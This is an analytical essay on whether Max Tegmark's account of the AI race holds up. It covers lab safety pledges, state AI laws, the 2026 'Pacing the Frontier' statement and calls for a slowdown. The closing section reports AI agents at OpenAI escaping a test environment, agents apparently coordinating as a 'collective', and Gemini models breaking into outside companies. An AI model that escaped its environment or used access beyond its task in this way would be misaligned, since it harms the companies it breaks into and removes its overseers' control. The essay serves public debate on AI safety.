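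Tegmark has answered most of these points, though not in direct reply to Hassabis. In his TIME article he mocked the objection "But China!", saying that a six-month pause would not change who won. He added that losing control to Chinese minds was surely less frightening than losing control to alien digital ones. In his interview with Albergotti he said that the China problem was overhyped and that technology lobbyists used it to block regulation. He argued that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than America had, and that the Communist Party wanted to stay in control and was terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow it.

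Tegmark argues that the United States and China could each begin by restraining their own companies, purely out of self-interest. The two governments would need to talk only afterwards, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war. At Web Summit he predicted that both countries would adopt national safety standards, "just like they did for medicines and airplanes". They would then start to worry about North Korea or another country building AGI, and would push the rest of the world into a treaty banning it until someone had solved the control problem.

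The first step of this argument is the best one, because a government that fears its own companies has a reason to regulate them whether or not it trusts its rival to do the same. But a ruling party that wants to stay in power could also decide to build AGI itself, under close supervision, especially if it thought the Americans were about to. Tegmark answers that nobody, including the Party, could keep control of it. His case on China therefore depends on both governments coming to share his view of the danger, which he predicts but has not shown.

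Tegmark told Albergotti that the easiest thing to regulate was access to large clusters of AI chips. He said few companies make the chips, and the clusters use so many megawatts that "you can detect it from space". Chipmakers could be required to check who their big customers are, as banks are. Others have since looked for practical ways to slow AI down. In July 2026, according to Democracy Now!, more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI company employees asked the US government to support tools that could "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems.

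Hassabis's warning about cheaper computing power is harder to answer. Safety standards have one advantage over a moratorium, because they have no end date after which everybody may rush ahead. But the rules would have to cover more people as the hardware needed for dangerous AI became cheaper, which Tegmark expects to happen. In the same interview, he said that the human brain uses about 20 watts to do many things GPT-4 could not do, so engineers would eventually need far less hardware too. He compared powerful small models to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase, which a satellite can't find.

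## Does the record support Tegmark's account?

The record supports two of Tegmark's claims fairly well. Labs have dropped or weakened safety promises, and none has visibly slowed down alone. His explanation of the race is less complete, because people who feared AI founded and funded some of the companies that now compete.

### The promises

In a February 2026 TechCrunch interview, Tegmark accused four labs of retreating from safety, with stronger grounds in some cases than in others. He said Google had dropped its slogan "Don't be evil" and then a longer pledge not to do harm with AI. He also said OpenAI had removed safety from its mission statement, xAI had shut down its safety team, and Anthropic had just abandoned its most important commitment.

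The slogan is a poor example because Google kept it in the last line of its code of conduct when it removed it from the preface in 2018. The pledge is a good example, since Google's 2018 AI principles listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms, and Google deleted that list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

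OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the filing for 2024 left out "safely". But the newer wording is close to that of OpenAI's 2018 charter, and a mission statement commits a company to very little. Tegmark had better evidence available. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a policy that explicitly allows for a race to the bottom.

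The charge against xAI rests on accounts from former employees, who told The Verge that little was left of its safety work. Elon Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. xAI's clearest documented lapse was smaller. It missed its own three-month deadline for revising the draft safety framework it published in February 2025.

Anthropic provides the strongest support for Tegmark's account. In 2023 it promised not to train more powerful models unless its safety measures were already adequate. In February 2026 it replaced this with a much narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Tegmark slightly overstated the original promise, since Anthropic never promised to be certain that its models were harmless. But Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that Anthropic dropped the promise because it made no sense to bind itself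 alone while competitors were advancing rapidly, which is also how Tegmark explains the race.

### Did any lab back binding rules?

Tegmark also said that none of these companies had backed binding safety regulation. Anthropic would dispute that. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, all of which are legally binding.

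These laws mainly require disclosure, however. Amodei says they are meant to make developers reveal their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. A company that publishes an alarming test result can still release the model. Amodei now wants to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", and so concedes much of Tegmark's point.

Musk is a clearer exception. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

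Tegmark's statement has been out of date since June 2026. Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His proposal is close to the agency Tegmark described to Reed Albergotti in 2023, but Tegmark would also forbid AI systems that can build their own successors.

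Two criticisms weigh against giving Anthropic too much credit. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, criticised Amodei's earlier plan to ask for transparency first and binding rules later. It argued that even the light rules of SB 53 passed almost three years after ChatGPT came out, so expecting stricter ones within a year looked like a reckless bet if Amodei believed his own warnings. A draft bill of Anthropic's leaked in October 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

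AI companies and their leaders have also spent money on both sides of the debate over regulation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has been among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a political group that fights strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Tegmark lumped the labs together, which hides this disagreement.

Tegmark often says that AI is less regulated than sandwiches. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview from July 2026, he imagined a health inspector who finds 18 rats in his kitchen and forbids him to sell food, but can't stop him when he says he will release superintelligent robots instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar joke, which Fortune (2026) called less true since California passed its AI law, SB 53. But SB 53 gives no inspector the power to stop a release, so the comparison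 still holds on the point that matters to Tegmark.

### Did safety advocates start the race?

Competition explains why a lab keeps racing once it has rivals. Some critics inside the AI safety movement blame the movement itself for giving rise to those rivals.

Their main example is Dario Amodei's work at OpenAI. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he became interested in language models partly for safety reasons. He wanted a model that people could talk to about human values, so that it could learn from their feedback. When larger models began to look dangerous, he argued that OpenAI should build them as fast as possible but delay their release, so that it would have a lead and time to make them safe.

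Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot, and some of his colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. In January 2020, his team also published its "scaling laws", which described how a model's performance improves with more data, more computing power and a larger network. Any competitor could read them as a reason to build bigger models.

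The critics argue that nobody else was ready to do this. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network GPT-3 uses, but its leaders did not combine the company's efforts on one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited until ChatGPT to spend heavily. On this view, safety-minded researchers brought the race forward by years, first at OpenAI and then by founding Anthropic to compete with it.

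The "years" are a guess. Google's transformer was public, computing power was getting cheaper, and somebody would probably have tried a very large model eventually. But Hao's history suggests that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of competitors who had hardly started. The bad Nash equilibrium in Tegmark's account describes labs that already have rivals, but in 2019 the expectation of a race was enough to make OpenAI speed up, and the other labs followed when they saw the results.

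Anthropic's defence is that having some cautious developers at the frontier is better than having none. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads Amodei as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. If that is true, a safety-minded lab that drops out changes little except who leads. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

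CA23 still rejects the strategy he or she infers from Anthropic's behaviour, which is to race to the most capable AI the company thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. This strategy would make Anthropic one of the drivers in Tegmark's fog analogy.

Anthropic's record gives some support to each side. It has backed laws that OpenAI resisted, but it also loosened its central promise because its competitors had not made the same one. Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2025) and said that the company's safety work makes the pressure harder to bear. A cautious lab may set an example, but the need to earn enough to stay at the frontier limits how cautious it can be.

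Tegmark does not ask in any of the statements described so far whether FLI itself helped to start the race. Musk and Ilya Sutskever were both at the San Juan meeting months before they co-founded OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn helped to fund both that meeting and Anthropic. But Musk was worried about DeepMind before the meeting, and Sam Altman proposed the new lab as an answer to Google. An account that blames only incentives leaves out the choices of these people, some of whom are Tegmark's friends.

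### The labs ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

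Amodei signed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both Altman and Amodei had refused to sign the pause letter in 2023.

The new request was much easier to accept. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, did not call for a stop or a pause. Their reason was that no company or country could slow down alone. This is Tegmark's explanation too, and the people he was describing now endorse it. It is also convenient for them, since their own companies need do nothing until governments have acted.

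Tegmark welcomed the statement on Democracy Now!. He said he had read almost all the signatories' comments, and that many of these workers were "really terrified" and many expected to lose control of AI within two years. However, a copy of the launch-day list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that only 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left a public comment. Another 267 had signed anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so these signatories may have had more ordinary reasons than fear of their employers.

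Calls to slow the race grew stronger in September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Within days, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an existential debate inside OpenAI. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

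Four days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), he argued that AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and that today's systems were already misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe if they were more capable. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him.

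Three of the main competitors had now publicly said they wanted the same thing. If trust was the only obstacle, this was the best chance yet for an agreement. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind the three state laws had already urged the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Congress. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

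### Has anyone slowed down?

There is little sign that labs have held back since September. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and in November it announced new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) argues that the trillion-dollar listing and the speed of development make a mockery of the company's talk of averting disaster. Release dates are an imperfect measure, because work on a model released in November probably began before September. Still, no lab has announced that it is training fewer or weaker models than it could.

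This shows that the labs have not slowed down without government, but not that they can't, as Tegmark claims. They do face real obstacles, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break US antitrust law, and only the government can give them a clear exemption. The labs would also need somebody to check on Google, Meta and the Chinese labs. Justin Cappos of New York University, quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, sees the same problem with ordinary safety controls, because competition gives companies little incentive to adopt them alone.

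The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. One of the six was SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so Musk's company has promised to form an internal safety team after reportedly losing one.

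Outside auditors are better than a lab checking itself. But the accord does not make the labs slow down, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces mostly embarrassment. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-time critic of the AI industry, said in October that self-regulation and the White House's frameworks were not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

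Trump's remarks point to a difficulty for Tegmark. Asked in July about controls on AI, the president said he did not want to restrict the companies and end up second to China, because "Whoever wins with AI is going to win." A government that thinks this way is in the same position as a lab, because it expects to lose if it stops alone. Asking it to end the race only moves the problem from labs to governments.

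On Democracy Now!, Tegmark disputed President Trump's claim that China had "virtually no controls". He said that China had cracked down on AI companions only weeks before and required labels on AI-generated content. He also repeated his comparison with Cold War nuclear agreements. Chinese rules about companions and labels are weak evidence of whether Beijing would limit its most powerful models. But there has been a modest step towards talks. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents.

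### Who gains from a slowdown?

Other critics think the labs' warnings are good for business. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, says that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He argues that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. He also thinks advanced AI is too powerful to centralise in a few companies.

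They have a point about incentives, because big companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, and a freeze on progress suits whoever is ahead when it starts. Amodei's proposal partly meets this objection by covering only models above a computing-power threshold, which exempts most start-ups. It would still burden a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic.

But self-interest doesn't explain everyone who wants a slowdown. Coxon gave up his job, and Musk, whose lab has mostly been trying to catch up, endorsed Amodei's call. Tegmark doesn't sell AI models. A company can also profit from a true warning, so the danger has to be judged on other evidence.

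### Rogue AI or human error?

The best-known evidence of this kind in 2026 was an accident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies. Tegmark described a single agent that spent four and a half days on a task and decided that the best way to do it was to hack its way out. Millar describes several agents that coordinated over months and called themselves a "collective".

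Tegmark called the episode a "canary in the coal mine" and said that AI systems now have goals of their own. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, debated this with him in a video for the New York Post. In his 11 October column, *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) writes that they disagreed on whether the escape showed rogue AI or human error.

Tegmark says the agent was trying to complete a task that OpenAI had given it, so the agent chose only the method. Cappos similarly says that a model will pursue its assigned goal by any available means unless its developers have trained it not to. People therefore made the mistake of giving the agent a way out, but they had also failed to predict its methods. The two descriptions are compatible, and the robot vacuum cleaner from the 2015 research list fits both.

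The choice between these two explanations matters more for what to do next. If the cause was carelessness, better security and liability for damage might be enough. If capable agents will keep finding routes that nobody thought to close, better security will only delay further breaches, and Tegmark's case for limits on the systems themselves becomes more persuasive. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. That makes it harder to blame one careless lab, although several labs in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

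Etzioni and Tegmark did agree that companies can't regulate themselves, and that an AI system should get only the access it needs for its task. Security engineers have long applied the second rule to people and ordinary software. But an AI agent with less access can do less work, so a lab that follows the rule strictly may lose customers to one that doesn't.
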